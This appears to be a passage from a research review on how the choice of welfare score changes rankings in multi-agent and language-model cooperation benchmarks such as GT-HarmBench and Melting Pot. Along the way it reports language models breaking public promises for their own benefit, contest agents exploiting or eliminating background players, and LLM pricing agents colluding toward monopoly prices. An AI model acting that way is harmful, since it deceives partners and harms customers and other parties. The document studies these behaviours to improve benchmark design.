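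With unequal rewards, these comparisons gave the low-reward agents bad incentives in Harvest. Even if everyone cooperated, those agents would fall behind and be penalised for it. Under inequity aversion, they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Under social value orientation, both types fired their beams equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time removed from the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-reward agents were targeting the high-reward ones, since removing a richer agent narrows the gap in rewards.

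Their remedy is to compare each agent's position within its own range. They illustrate it with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the second prisoner has a previous conviction and always serves five extra years:

| Outcome | Years served (first, second) | Payoffs scaled to each prisoner's range |
|---|---|---|
| Neither betrays the other | 1, 6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Only the second betrays | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |
| Only the first betrays | 0, 8 | 1, 0 |
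| Both betray | 2, 7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

When only the second prisoner betrays, the betrayer serves five years and the other prisoner serves three, so the raw payoffs make the betrayer look like the disadvantaged one. The scaled payoffs correctly show who exploited whom. However, they are also equal when neither prisoner betrays, although one serves six years and the other serves one. This is reasonable for judging how the prisoners behaved towards each other, but a benchmark that used the scaled payoffs to judge how well they fared would assume that the extra five years don't matter.

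Demir and colleagues made two further changes to both methods. They gave some agents a stronger incentive to be fair than others, for example 1.5 times as strong for the high-reward agents in Harvest. They also had agents observe the rewards of nearby agents and pass on estimates of the rest, rather than assuming that every agent can always see everyone's rewards.

The modified methods did better over ten training runs. In the unequal version of Coins, agents with no concern for fairness took coins of both colours and ended with an average return of zero. Inequity aversion helped somewhat, though less for the high-reward agent. Its modified version led both agents to collect only their own coins. Social value orientation improved little on selfish learning until it was modified. In Harvest, both modified methods raised returns and closed the gap in how much time the two types of agent spent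 removed from the game.

The changes also improved the methods when agents differed in abilities rather than rewards. In a version of Harvest where half the agents had wider beams, ordinary inequity aversion widened the differences between the two types, while the modified version removed them. These experiments tested all three changes together, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from range scaling. The fairness weights were also set by hand for each type of agent.

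This method sets each agent's range from the lowest and highest running totals the agent has had so far. Demir and colleagues found that the ranges settled quickly during training. But an agent that others have always kept poor will have a low maximum. If its total has never exceeded 2, it scores 1 whenever it reaches 2, while an agent with a range of 0 to 20 scores 0.5 with a total of 10. The formula would then rank the poorer agent ahead. Philosophers raise a similar concern about people who have learned to want little because they never had much.

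### Gains over a baseline

A researcher can measure each agent's gain over a single baseline, such as its disagreement point, instead of using two extremes. Kalai's score is the lowest such gain. It doesn't change when a constant is added to both a role's payoffs and its disagreement point. But the agents still have no common unit, so rescaling one role's payoffs and disagreement point can change the score. With disagreement points of zero, for example, dividing role 3's payoffs by 10 changes the winner under Kalai's score from D to B.

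Dividing each agent's gain by its baseline also removes the unit. An agent that would earn 20 alone and gets 30 gains 50%. But an agent that goes from 1 to 3 gains 200%, so tiny baselines can dominate the result. Percentages also require payoffs with a natural zero, and they are undefined for an agent that would earn nothing alone.

Sourbut and colleagues point out that researchers can identify cooperation without a common scale by checking whether agents achieved mutual gains. Among the five teams, this test is enough only to rank E last. To rank outcomes that favour different agents, somebody has to supply weights. Sourbut and colleagues suggest that these could come from the principals' instructions, the rates at which agents can exchange goods, or how much each agent can produce with the same resources. They add that these weights may not be fair.

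## How often the choice of score changes the ranking

Even when payoffs share a meaningful unit, scores can rank two teams differently if members of at least one team earn different amounts. If the members of each team all earn the same non-negative amount, as in a team game with a shared reward, every score except payoff gaps ranks the teams the same way.

A weaker condition also guarantees agreement. If no payoff is negative, the mean, the minimum, root Nash welfare and the Gini-adjusted score all lie between a team's lowest payoff and its mean, so they rank two teams in the same order whenever one team's lowest payoff is above the other's mean. This puts team E last among the five imaginary teams but leaves A to D unranked, because their ranges all include 10.

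Payoffs can be unequal because the game is asymmetric, like the concert game in which Bach gives (4, 1). They can also be unequal in a symmetric game if the agents settle into different roles, as when some clean the river in Clean Up and others eat. How often scores disagree depends on how common these situations are. Two papers from 2026 that scored the same agents in several ways got very different results.

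### GT-HarmBench

Cobben and colleagues built GT-HarmBench from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of about 1,600 risks. GPT-5.1 picked out 604 that involve strategic interaction, matched each to one or more of six simple games, and wrote a story for each match, with one version per player. After filtering, 1,535 stories remained. Fifteen language models, since superseded, read both versions without seeing any numerical payoffs and chose an action for each player. A pair of choices counts as a success if it leads to the outcome with the highest welfare.

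| Game | Structure | Scenarios | Success on sum | On minimum | On Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defecting always pays, but mutual defection is worse for both than cooperation | 490 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Chicken | Aggression pays if the other backs down and is disastrous if neither does | 379 | 77% | 77% | 74% |
| Stag Hunt | A risky option pays most, but only if both choose it | 317 | 57% | 57% | 57% |
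| Coordination | Any match is equally good | 180 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match but prefer different options | 141 | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| No Conflict | One option is best for both | 28 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The sum, the minimum and the Nash product rank the same outcomes highest in 90% of the scenarios, and all the exceptions are in Chicken. Suppose each player gets 4 if both back down and −8 if neither does. If only one backs down, that player gets 1 and the other gets 7. The sum is 8 whether one or both back down, so either outcome counts as a success under that measure. The minimum is 4 if both back down and 1 if only one does. The Nash products, measured from the game's lowest payoff of −8, are 12 × 12 = 144 and 9 × 15 = 135. Under the minimum and the Nash product, therefore, only the outcome in which both back down counts as a success.

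Ties like this occur in 33% of the Chicken scenarios. In another 6%, the one-sided outcome has a strictly higher sum, as it would with payoffs of 8 and 1. These roughly 23 scenarios, out of 1,535 in total, are the only ones in which the sum and the minimum rank the two outcomes in opposite order. The Nash product can rank either outcome higher. With payoffs of 8 and 1, it ranks mutual caution higher if the disaster gives each player −5 (81 to 78) and the one-sided outcome higher if it gives each player −10 (198 to 196).

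The results for individual models show how much this matters. The last column of this table comes from weighting the published results for each game by its number of scenarios:

| Model | Chicken, sum | Chicken, minimum | Chicken, Nash | All games, sum | All games, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 92% | 97% | 93% | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 97% | 92% | 63% | 64% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 27% | 26% | 48% | 46% |
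| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87% | 93% | 88% | 46% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54% | 40% | 42% | 35% | 31% |

Switching to the minimum helps cautious models and hurts models that often produce one-sided outcomes. But the top six models keep their places, and the only clear change is that DeepSeek V3.2 overtakes Qwen3 8B near the bottom, by about a point. How researchers combine the games matters more. If each of the six games had equal weight, Gemini 3 Flash would rise from about eighth place to about fifth, even with the sum as the score.

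Cobben and colleagues also tested whether their results depend on the specific payoffs GPT-5.1 wrote. For each scenario, they drew 1,000 new sets of payoffs that kept every player's order of preference, then recalculated which outcome had the highest sum, leaving the models' choices unchanged. The best outcome changed in 67% of the draws for Chicken, mostly because the new payoffs broke a tie, and never changed in the other games. Average success fell by 8 percentage points, but the new ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.99 with the original, and no model moved more than two places.

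This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the exact payoffs, but it doesn't test the choice of score, since every redraw used the sum. The result for the Prisoner's Dilemma was also guaranteed, because mutual cooperation had a higher sum than one player exploiting the other in all 490 of those scenarios, and the redraws had to preserve this. Without that rule, some draws would have resembled the weapons game with a payoff of 7 for accelerating alone, where exploitation has the higher sum but not the higher minimum.

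The design of the games is also a large part of why the scores agree. All the games are symmetric, so players who choose the same action normally get the same payoff. In every game except Chicken and Battle of the Sexes, the best outcome gives the players equal payoffs. Battle of the Sexes has two best outcomes that nearly mirror each other, such as (5, 3) and (3, 5), and every impartial score treats them alike. The benchmark would exclude the asymmetric concert game, in which Bach has the higher sum and Stravinsky has the higher minimum. Cobben and colleagues chose symmetric games to separate the problem of cooperation from differences in power, and they expect their findings to hold in asymmetric versions. That may be true of how often models fail, but there is little reason to expect the scores to agree as much in asymmetric games.

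Counting successes also hides some disagreement between measures. In the weapons game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, exploitation (5, 0) scores higher than mutual defection (1, 1) by the sum but lower by the minimum. GT-HarmBench counts both outcomes as failures. Averaging the payoffs would show the difference, especially in cross-play, where one-sided outcomes are more common. With other models as partners, Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded in 67% of scenarios instead of 88%, mostly because it cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and its partners defected.

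### Groups that divide the work

Mohamed and colleagues' games also have symmetric rules, but agents play them many times and can settle into roles. The researchers compared ten kinds of learner in each of three games. One kind is selfish, and each of the others has one of three social preferences: benevolence (wanting the others to do well), aversion to inequality, or a fixed balance between its own rewards and the others'. Some of the learners with social preferences observe the other agents' rewards, and others estimate them from what they see. The researchers used a few training runs to choose each learner's settings, then retrained it from scratch eight times.

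Two of the three games are Clean Up, which has five agents, and Commons Harvest, which has seven. In Commons Harvest, apple patches stop regrowing if agents strip them. In the third game, Escape Room, five agents each choose at every step to wait, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever. If at least three agents pull it at once, the door opens and everyone standing there earns 10 points. The best possible total is 17, with two agents earning 10 each and three losing 1 each.

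| Game | Group | Sum | Root Nash welfare | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | Nobody pulls the lever | 0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Escape Room | The same agents always pull it | 17 | 7.0 | −1 |
| Escape Room | Agents share the lever role | 13.1 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| Clean Up | Selfish | 248 | 37 | 5 |
| Clean Up | Benevolent, observes rewards | 1,530 | 70 | 0 |
| Clean Up | Inequality-averse, observes rewards | 964 | 178 | 96 |
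| Clean Up | Benevolent, estimates rewards | 1,286 | 214 | 83 |
| Clean Up | Inequality-averse, estimates rewards | 1,353 | 270 | 252 |
| Commons Harvest | Selfish | 211 | 30.1 | 27.9 |
| Commons Harvest | Benevolent, observes rewards | 657 | 5.6 | 0.6 |
| Commons Harvest | Benevolent, estimates rewards | 416 | 35.9 | 8.5 |

In Escape Room, each score ranks the three groups differently. The group with fixed roles has the highest total but the lowest minimum, below a group that never opens the door. The agents that share the role keep a record of everyone's average returns, and each agent's own gains count for less in its training if it has been ahead. Sharing costs about a quarter of the maximum total, because the agents don't agree on whose turn it is and often too many or too few of them pull the lever. (The Nash figures depend on the constant added before multiplying, which is 6 in this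 game. Adding 1 would have put the group with fixed roles last.)

In Clean Up, the choice of score reverses the ranking of two groups, and the reversal is well outside the margins of error. Benevolent learners that observe rewards collect about 60% more apples than inequality-averse learners that also observe them, but the inequality-averse group's root Nash welfare is two and a half times as high. Its poorest member gets 96 apples, while the benevolent group's poorest member gets none. Even the selfish group, which hardly cleans at all, has a slightly higher lowest payoff than the most productive group.

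In Commons Harvest, the sum and the minimum rank the three groups in opposite orders, and the Nash score gives a third order. In the group with a total of 657, one agent takes about 560 apples. The other six average about 16 each, roughly half of what selfish agents get, so all the extra production goes to one agent. None of the groups Lorenz-dominates another, so ranking them requires choosing a score.

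Scoring by the minimum favours the selfish agents in this game, which is odd for a cooperation benchmark. These agents strip the patches almost at once, eating their apples at step 46 of 1,000 on average, and their payoffs are similar because nobody gets much. Mohamed and colleagues also trained a control group whose agents ignored each other's outcomes and only had their own rewards rescaled. This group had the highest Nash welfare and the highest minimum of any group in the game, so neither score is reliable evidence here that agents care about one another.

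The published results also allow a count of how often the scores disagree. Ten kinds of learner make 45 pairs, and this table gives the number of pairs that each score orders differently from the sum:

| Game | Root Nash welfare | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | 0 of 45 | 28 of 45 |
| Clean Up | 23 of 45 | 29 of 45 |
| Commons Harvest | 18 of 45 | 22 of 45 |

The Nash product reverses four of the ten pairs among the five imaginary teams, and the minimum reverses five. Reversals are even more common among the trained groups in Clean Up. Some of these involve groups with such close scores that new training runs could change their order on a single score. The learners were also deliberately given different social preferences, so they probably differ more in how they share than typical benchmark entries would.

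The choice of score mattered less for tuning a single kind of learner. Selecting settings by Nash welfare instead of the sum changed the choice in 18 of 63 cases in Clean Up, across groups of three, five and seven agents, and in 15 of 126 cases in Escape Room. Across most Clean Up settings, groups that produce more also have higher Nash welfare, because unproductive groups leave everyone with little. With five agents, the two measures diverge only above about 1,000 apples, where some groups keep improving on both and others produce more but leave some members with almost nothing. A benchmark's scores could therefore agree while agents are weak and disagree once they improve.

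In a further experiment, two of the five agents in Clean Up valued an apple at 2 points instead of 1. In every group, these agents ate about as many apples as the others and ended with about twice the return. Payoffs can therefore be unequal even when apples and work are divided equally, so different scores can still rank the results differently.

### Training on one score and judging by another

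The sum and a fairer score don't always conflict. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained all the agents in a group to maximise one shared objective. For α other than 1, it adds up the following term over the agents:

$$\frac{(\nu+V_i)^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $V_i$ is agent i's expected return, and ν is a small constant that keeps the expression in brackets positive. At α = 1, a logarithm replaces this term. If ν is ignored, these objectives rank outcomes the same way as the averages $M_p$ with p = 1 − α, so they match the sum at α = 0 and the Nash product at α = 1, and approach the minimum as α increases further.

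Xu and colleagues compared training at α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with training on the sum, and reported total apples eaten and the Gini coefficient. In Commons Harvest, the fairer objectives led to slightly more apples and lower inequality, so the sum and the Gini-adjusted score must both rank them above training on the sum. In Clean Up, inequality was again lower, but the gain in apples was minimal. These small gains in apples are weak evidence, because the shaded bands on the learning curves show how much results fluctuated over time, not how much they varied between training runs.

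The two measures conflicted when used to compare different fair methods. In Commons Harvest, an earlier algorithm based on the Nash objective collected more apples than one of the new algorithms, which had a lower Gini coefficient. If the earlier algorithm collected 10% more apples, the new one would have the higher Gini-adjusted score only if its value of 1 − G were more than 10% higher.

A score can also be a good measure of outcomes but a poor training objective. During training, α sets how much extra weight goes to improvements for agents with low returns. Ignoring the constant, an agent with an expected return of 10 gets 10 times the weight of one with 100 when α is 1, and about 32 times when α is 1.5. Xu and colleagues found that training became unstable when α was above 1, because the worst learners then dominated it. A designer who prefers a measure close to the minimum return may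 therefore get better results on that measure by training agents with a lower α.

### Deciding which lies are selfish

Sometimes a welfare measure affects how researchers describe behaviour as well as how they rank it. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine language models keep public promises. The researchers assigned each player a promise and told the model every player's promise. The model then chose its real action in private. Across six games with three to five players, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases.

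Shi and colleagues sort these lies by their effects, assuming that everyone else keeps their word. A lie is "win-win" if it benefits the liar without lowering collective welfare, and "selfish" if it benefits the liar and lowers it. A lie that doesn't benefit the liar is "altruistic" if it raises collective welfare and "sabotaging" if it doesn't. On average, the models told a win-win lie 72.9% of the time when one was possible, compared with 38.4% for selfish lies.

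Collective welfare has a different definition in each game. In the Public Goods game it is total contributions, in a fishing game it is whether the lake survives, and in the Weakest Link game it is the lowest effort anyone makes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that other definitions could move some lies into other categories. The published payoff formulas make it possible to find examples, such as these with three players, where the first player breaks its promise:

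| Game | Promises | First player's real action | Payoffs if all keep their promises | Payoffs after the lie | Study's label | Label using the sum | Label using the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | Give 5, 0, 0 | Gives 0 | (2.5, 7.5, 7.5) | (5, 5, 5) | Selfish | Selfish | Win-win |
| Fishing | Catch 5, 5, 4 | Catches 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 5, 4) | Altruistic | Altruistic | Sabotaging |
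| Weakest Link | Effort 5, 1, 1 | Makes no effort | (−7, 1, 1) | (0, −2, −2) | Selfish | Win-win | Win-win |

In the first example, the liar withdraws from an arrangement in which it alone contributes, and everyone ends up equal. In the second, it saves the lake by not fishing, which helps both of the others. But its own payoff is still zero, so the minimum doesn't rise and the lie would count as sabotage under the scheme. In the third, the lie counts as selfish because the lowest effort falls, even though the total payoff and the lowest payoff both rise.

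The choice of welfare measure changes the result in a minority of cases. In the three-player Public Goods game, giving nothing after promising something is always selfish on the study's measure. If welfare is measured by the lowest payoff any player gets, the same lie counts as win-win only when the liar had promised at least twice as much as either partner, which is true of 27 of the 180 possible combinations of promises. So the finding that models often break promises for their own benefit doesn't depend on the welfare measure, but the share of those lies that count as harmful to the group does.

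### Testing a benchmark's sensitivity

GT-HarmBench and the experiments by Mohamed and colleagues differ too much for an average of their results to mean anything. The choice of score is likely to matter most when somebody has to do costly work that mainly benefits others, and when agents are capable enough to produce a surplus worth dividing. It should matter little when every good outcome is an equal one. A designer can check where a particular benchmark falls without running any new episodes, as long as the payoff profiles are available:

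1. Calculate each agent's average payoff, then each team's lowest payoff and mean. If these ranges don't overlap for any two teams and no payoff is negative, the sum, the minimum, the Nash product with disagreement points of zero, and the Gini-adjusted score all give the same ranking.
2. Otherwise, rank the teams by every score under consideration, keeping the agents' behaviour fixed. Report how many pairs change order and how far any team moves, as well as the rank correlation, which can be high even when the first two places swap.
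3. Resample the episodes or training runs to see which of those changes are larger than the noise. The most productive group in Clean Up collected 1,530 apples, give or take 289, and the most equal group collected 1,353, give or take 93. The sum therefore has no reliable preference between them, while the Nash score and the minimum both clearly favour the equal group.
4. Check whether the games allow unequal outcomes at all. If they don't, add some asymmetric games or games with costly roles before concluding that the choice of score is unimportant.

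If the winner changes, the designer can repeat the ranking with the averages $M_p$ for a range of values of p and publish the values at which the winner changes. Readers can then see how much extra weight on the worse-off it takes to change the result.

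## Whose payoffs count, and when they are averaged

Which agents a score covers can matter more than which score a researcher picks. Suppose role 1 in the three-role game belongs to a fixed co-player that comes with the benchmark, and only the agents in roles 2 and 3 are under test. If the benchmark scores only those two, the five teams look like this:

| Team | Co-player's payoff | Payoffs scored | Sum | Minimum | Nash product | Gini-adjusted |
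|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | (9, 3) | 12 | 3 | 27 | 4.5 |
| B | 2 | (22, 22) | 44 | 22 | 484 | 22 |
| C | 7 | (14, 16) | 30 | 14 | 224 | 14.5 |
| D | 10 | (10, 10) | 20 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| E | 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The four scores each had a different winner when they covered everyone. Now all four give the same ranking, with B first, although B's co-player gets only 2.

### Melting Pot

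Melting Pot, a widely used suite of multi-agent games, scores agents in this way. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it to test how well agents deal with strangers. Each scenario combines a substrate, which is the physical part of a game, such as the map, objects and rules, with a background population of ready-made agents that the agents under test have never met. Researchers can train their own agents, the focal population, on the substrate for as long as they like, but these agents can't keep learning during the test.

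Leibo and colleagues compare this to a self-driving car company not knowing whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Focal agents outnumber background agents in "resident" scenarios and are outnumbered by them in "visitor" scenarios. A third kind of scenario fills every position with copies of one focal agent to test what happens if everyone behaves that way. The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios and added games in which players have different roles.

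The main score is the focal per-capita return:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i R_i$$

Here $R_i$ is player i's expected return, $c_i$ is 1 for focal players and 0 for background players, and m is the number of focal players. Agapiou and colleagues wanted a single measure for the whole suite, and the total return of all players would not work because it is always zero in zero-sum games. There are other reasons to leave out the background players. If one focal agent visits a large group, the total mostly measures the group's returns. Some background players are also aggressors, and a focal agent defending itself may have good reason to lower their payoffs.

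However, the formula also gives a focal agent credit for gaining 1 point by costing a background agent 10. Leibo and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the background agents' average return and equality as well. They tried this on ordinary self-interested agents and on "prosocial" versions that had trained on the group's average reward. The prosocial versions generally had lower focal scores, partly because they had only learned to cooperate and defectors exploited them. But background agents usually earned more in their company, so the two measures favoured different agents. In the Chicken game, the background agents' returns rose a lot and became slightly less equal, probably because not all of them found a prosocial agent to exploit. (The equality measure treats negative returns as zero, so it can't distinguish a background agent that broke even from one that lost heavily.)

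### The Melting Pot contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) defines cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, measured by the total payoff of all players. Yet the public contest it describes, held in 2023, ranked teams by focal return alone. The organizers relied on choosing scenarios in which agents could do well for themselves while promoting welfare, but that doesn't rule out agents doing well without promoting welfare.

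The contest used four substrates:

- Clean Up has seven players.
- In a Prisoner's Dilemma for eight players, the resources a player collects determine how far it cooperates when it meets another.
- In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players benefit if most berries are the same colour, but they prefer different colours.
- In Territory: Rooms, nine players earn rewards by claiming walls and can permanently eliminate each other.

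Seventy-three teams entered the development phase, which had 22 public scenarios. The 23 teams in the final faced 51 new scenarios, with 80 episodes per scenario. Eight finalists beat the best of the organisers' reference agents.

The winning team wrote its agents' rules by hand. According to the *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, its agents in Territory: Rooms began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, and any neighbour that didn't perform the same sequence had to be a background player. From step 70, the agents broke through walls to take more territory and attacked background players within reach. Another leading team wanted its agents to cooperate with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but to defect or cooperate only weakly with everyone else.

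Trivedi and colleagues compared focal and background returns for the top twelve teams. High focal returns often came with low background returns, and the problem was worst for hand-written rules. In one video, two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared its territory. In Clean Up, focal agents lined up to recognise each other, started cleaning so that the background agents would join in, and then left to eat apples.

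The organisers also checked whether a few extreme episodes had decided the ranking. They recalculated it with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the episodes and averages the rest. The teams stayed in the same order, though the gaps between them were much smaller. This is good evidence that lucky episodes don't explain the ranking. But because the check used only focal returns, it couldn't detect a team that exploited the background agents in every episode.

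Trivedi and colleagues concluded that several welfare metrics would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour. That depends on whose payoffs the metrics include. Two focal agents that kill a background agent and divide the land equally score well on the sum, the minimum and the Nash product of their own payoffs. Including the background agents' payoffs is therefore more important than adding another welfare function. The successor contest, run by Smith and colleagues, included background agents when it counted how many agents cooperated.

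### Ability profiles

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest to find out whether the high scorers were also the more prosocial agents. The organisers had labelled each final scenario with the cooperative demands it made, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. Tešić and colleagues dropped duplicate labels and any that didn't go with lower scores, which left seven. For each entry, they then estimated the probability $\theta_j$ that it had the ability to meet demand j, and a "base chance" ρ of succeeding when a demand was absent. The expected score in a scenario is

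$$\prod_{j=1}^{7}\left[\delta_j\theta_j + (1-\delta_j)\rho\right]$$

where $\delta_j$ is 1 if the scenario makes demand j and 0 otherwise. Because the model multiplies the seven terms, small differences in ρ matter. In a scenario with no demands, the expected score is 0.70 if ρ is 0.95 but only 0.48 if ρ is 0.90.

High scorers were not consistently more prosocial. They did better on some abilities, but some lower-scoring entries clearly outperformed some of them on reciprocity and following conventions. The entries hardly differed on teaching and forgiveness. The high scorers had higher base chances, so they gained much of their advantage in scenarios that required none of these abilities. Tešić and colleagues suspect that some teams, including ones with trained agents, had specialised in situations where cooperation wasn't beneficial.

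This is weaker evidence about prosociality than the names of the abilities suggest, because the model estimates all of them from focal returns. An entry that exploited reciprocating background agents could get a high rating for reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that a high base chance may also reflect general competence. Some demands appeared in only a few scenarios. The organisers' comparison with background returns is more direct evidence that winning agents harmed others.

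### People outside the game

A score that covers every player can still miss people who aren't playing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language models set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each model was told to maximise its firm's long-run profit, with no suggestion that it should collude, and could communicate only through its prices. In the main experiment with GPT-4, prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions tested, and total profits came close to monopoly levels under one of them. Results with GPT-5.2 were similar.

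The agents tended to respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices, and they wrote about wanting to avoid price wars. When the researchers inserted a plan to avoid a price war into an agent's notes, the agent set higher prices. The same kind of reciprocity sustains cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, so a benchmark that counts only the firms' payoffs would reward it.

The demand formula in the experiment makes it possible to calculate what is at stake. These are the results per period at competitive and monopoly prices, where the customers' gain is how much better off they are than if neither product existed:

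| Prices | Profit of each firm | Customers' total gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 22.3 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| Monopoly | 33.7 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

If only the firms count, monopoly prices raise the sum, the minimum and the Nash product, and the firms earn the same as each other in both cases. If customers count too, monopoly prices lower the sum, but the effect on the minimum and the Nash product depends on how the customers are counted. If they count as one agent, the minimum still rises, from 22.3 to 32.7, and so does the Nash product. If they count as 100 separate people, the minimum falls from 0.72 to 0.33 and the Nash product falls sharply. A designer who adds "the public" as a single player may therefore still reward collusion when scoring by the minimum or the Nash product.

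Agents can also collude by dividing a market between them, as language models did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) when choosing how much of several goods to sell. The paper describes this as cooperative behaviour, which is accurate if only the firms' payoffs count.

### Averaging before or after scoring

Once a designer has decided whose payoffs count, the score can still depend on when the averaging happens, as it did for the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). If two agents alternate between those payoffs, a researcher can average each agent's payoffs first, or score each episode and average the results:

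| Score | Payoffs averaged first | Each episode scored first |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 10 |
| Minimum | 5 | 0 |
| Nash product | 25 | 0 |
| Gini-adjusted | 5 | 2.5 |

The sum is the same whether the researcher averages payoffs across episodes first or scores each episode first, because the average of a total equals the total of the averages. The minimum, root Nash welfare and the Gini-adjusted score can only stay the same or fall when the researcher scores each episode first, since good and bad episodes no longer offset each other. The Nash product without the root can rise or fall. If two episodes have payoffs of (1, 1) and (9, 9), the product is 25 when payoffs are averaged first and 41 when each episode is scored first.

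The order can also reverse a ranking. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one option yields (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal probability and another always yields (1, 1). Averaging the payoffs before multiplying them gives the first option a score of 2.25 and the second a score of 1. Multiplying before averaging gives the first option 0 and the second 1. The survey recommends averaging first when the same user collects the results of many episodes, and scoring each episode first when every episode serves a different user. For instance, a patient who receives a treatment only once does not benefit from a good average.

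Researchers can also apply a score at every step within an episode. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, argue that the right timescale depends on how quickly harm builds up, and that one problem can involve several. In their example, three employees with different skills share three jobs that expose them to a toxin. The harm from a dose rises fastest at around 25 units a day or 400 a month. The most skilled employee receives about 17.5 units a day from the worst job, which is fairly safe for a day but adds up to 525 over a 30-day month. Either of the others would receive 28 or 56 units in a day. If only daily harm counts, the most skilled employee should always do the worst job, but the monthly total is a reason to share it.

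The same issue arises in the Escape Room group that shared the lever role. An agent loses a point each time it pulls the lever, so the group's lowest payoff is above zero only because Mohamed and colleagues averaged payoffs over time.

### Fair chances and fair outcomes

Economists have disputed the same question since Diamond objected to Harsanyi. Tossing a coin between Ann and Bob for a prize worth 4, instead of giving it to Ann, leaves the sum unchanged but gives Bob what Diamond called a "fair shake" in 1967, as quoted in *Fairness and risk attitudes*. Ann and Bob can each expect 2 from the toss, so it raises the minimum from 0 to 2 if each person's payoffs are averaged first. The minimum stays at 0 if each outcome is scored separately, because one of them always gets nothing.

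Diamond's view conflicts with independence, a standard axiom of rational choice, which implies that if two options are equally good, any lottery between them is exactly as good as either. Giving the prize to Ann and giving it to Bob seem equally good, so by this axiom the coin toss can't be better than either. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalises the example and finds that even very weak requirements of fair chances contradict the axiom.

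Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, finds serious problems with both approaches. Judging only by expectations can mean approving a change that is certain to end badly. He imagines a change in climate that will help either the high or the low latitudes and badly hurt the other. Everyone's expectations might be as good as before, even though the final distribution would be much worse in either case.

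Judging only by outcomes can mean overruling the agents even when no inequality is involved. Suppose a designer adds up the square roots of payoffs to favour the worse-off. Two agents can either get 4 each for certain or toss a coin that gives them 9 each or 0 each. Both expect more from the coin toss, 4.5 instead of 4, and their payoffs are equal whatever happens. But the square roots add up to 4 for the certain option and only 3 on average for the coin toss, so the measure favours the certain option.

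Fleurbaey solves this by converting each outcome into the equal payoff that would be just as good, then averaging those payoffs. The coin toss is then worth 4.5, which is also its value to each agent. The minimum, root Nash welfare and the Gini-adjusted score already work this way, because all three give a score of x when everybody gets x. The plain Nash product doesn't, and it scores the coin toss higher (40.5 on average) than a certain (5, 5) (25), although both agents would rather have the certain option. Researchers who score each episode separately should therefore use root Nash welfare rather than the plain product.

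This method doesn't satisfy Diamond, since it still gives no credit for tossing the coin. Fleurbaey replies that if having had a chance matters to Bob, it should be part of Bob's utility. That is hard to do in a benchmark whose rewards count only points. But a benchmark usually has many episodes, and agents that take turns each receive their share, whereas a single coin toss leaves one person with nothing. The case for averaging first is therefore stronger for repeated play than for Diamond's example, provided the same agents, working for the same owners, play all the episodes.

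### Roles, training runs and environments

Averages over roles raise the same problem. If team A's agents rotate through the roles, the team's minimum payoff is 16 when a researcher averages by agent but 3 when averaging by role. As with Harsanyi's equal chances, the higher figure is appropriate only if users' agents will also rotate after deployment.

Researchers should calculate the welfare score within each training run and only then average across runs. Suppose a researcher trains three separate groups with different random seeds, and each group ends up with payoffs of 36, 9 and 3. Agent 1 gets the 36 in the first group, agent 2 in the second and agent 3 in the third. Averaging the payoffs by agent number could give a perfectly equal (16, 16, 16), although every group is very unequal. No agent belongs to more than one group, so none receives that average.

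Within a run, however, scoring each episode separately counts ordinary luck as inequality. If seven equally good agents each average 10 points, and their payoffs vary independently from episode to episode with a standard deviation of 4, the lowest payoff in an episode averages about 4.6, however many episodes they play.

Averaging over environments also requires a common scale. Melting Pot rescales the focal returns in each scenario so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. Those are often an agent that acts at random and an "exploiter" trained on that very scenario. Agapiou and colleagues describe several cases where this failed:

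- In some scenarios, the exploiter did no better than the random agent, so the top of the scale was too low and other agents looked better than they were.
- In one cooking scenario, the random agent did best of all because it kept out of the way of the competent background agents.
- In Coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. If the random agent gets −200 and the best agent gets 10, for example, one that earns nothing scores 0.95.

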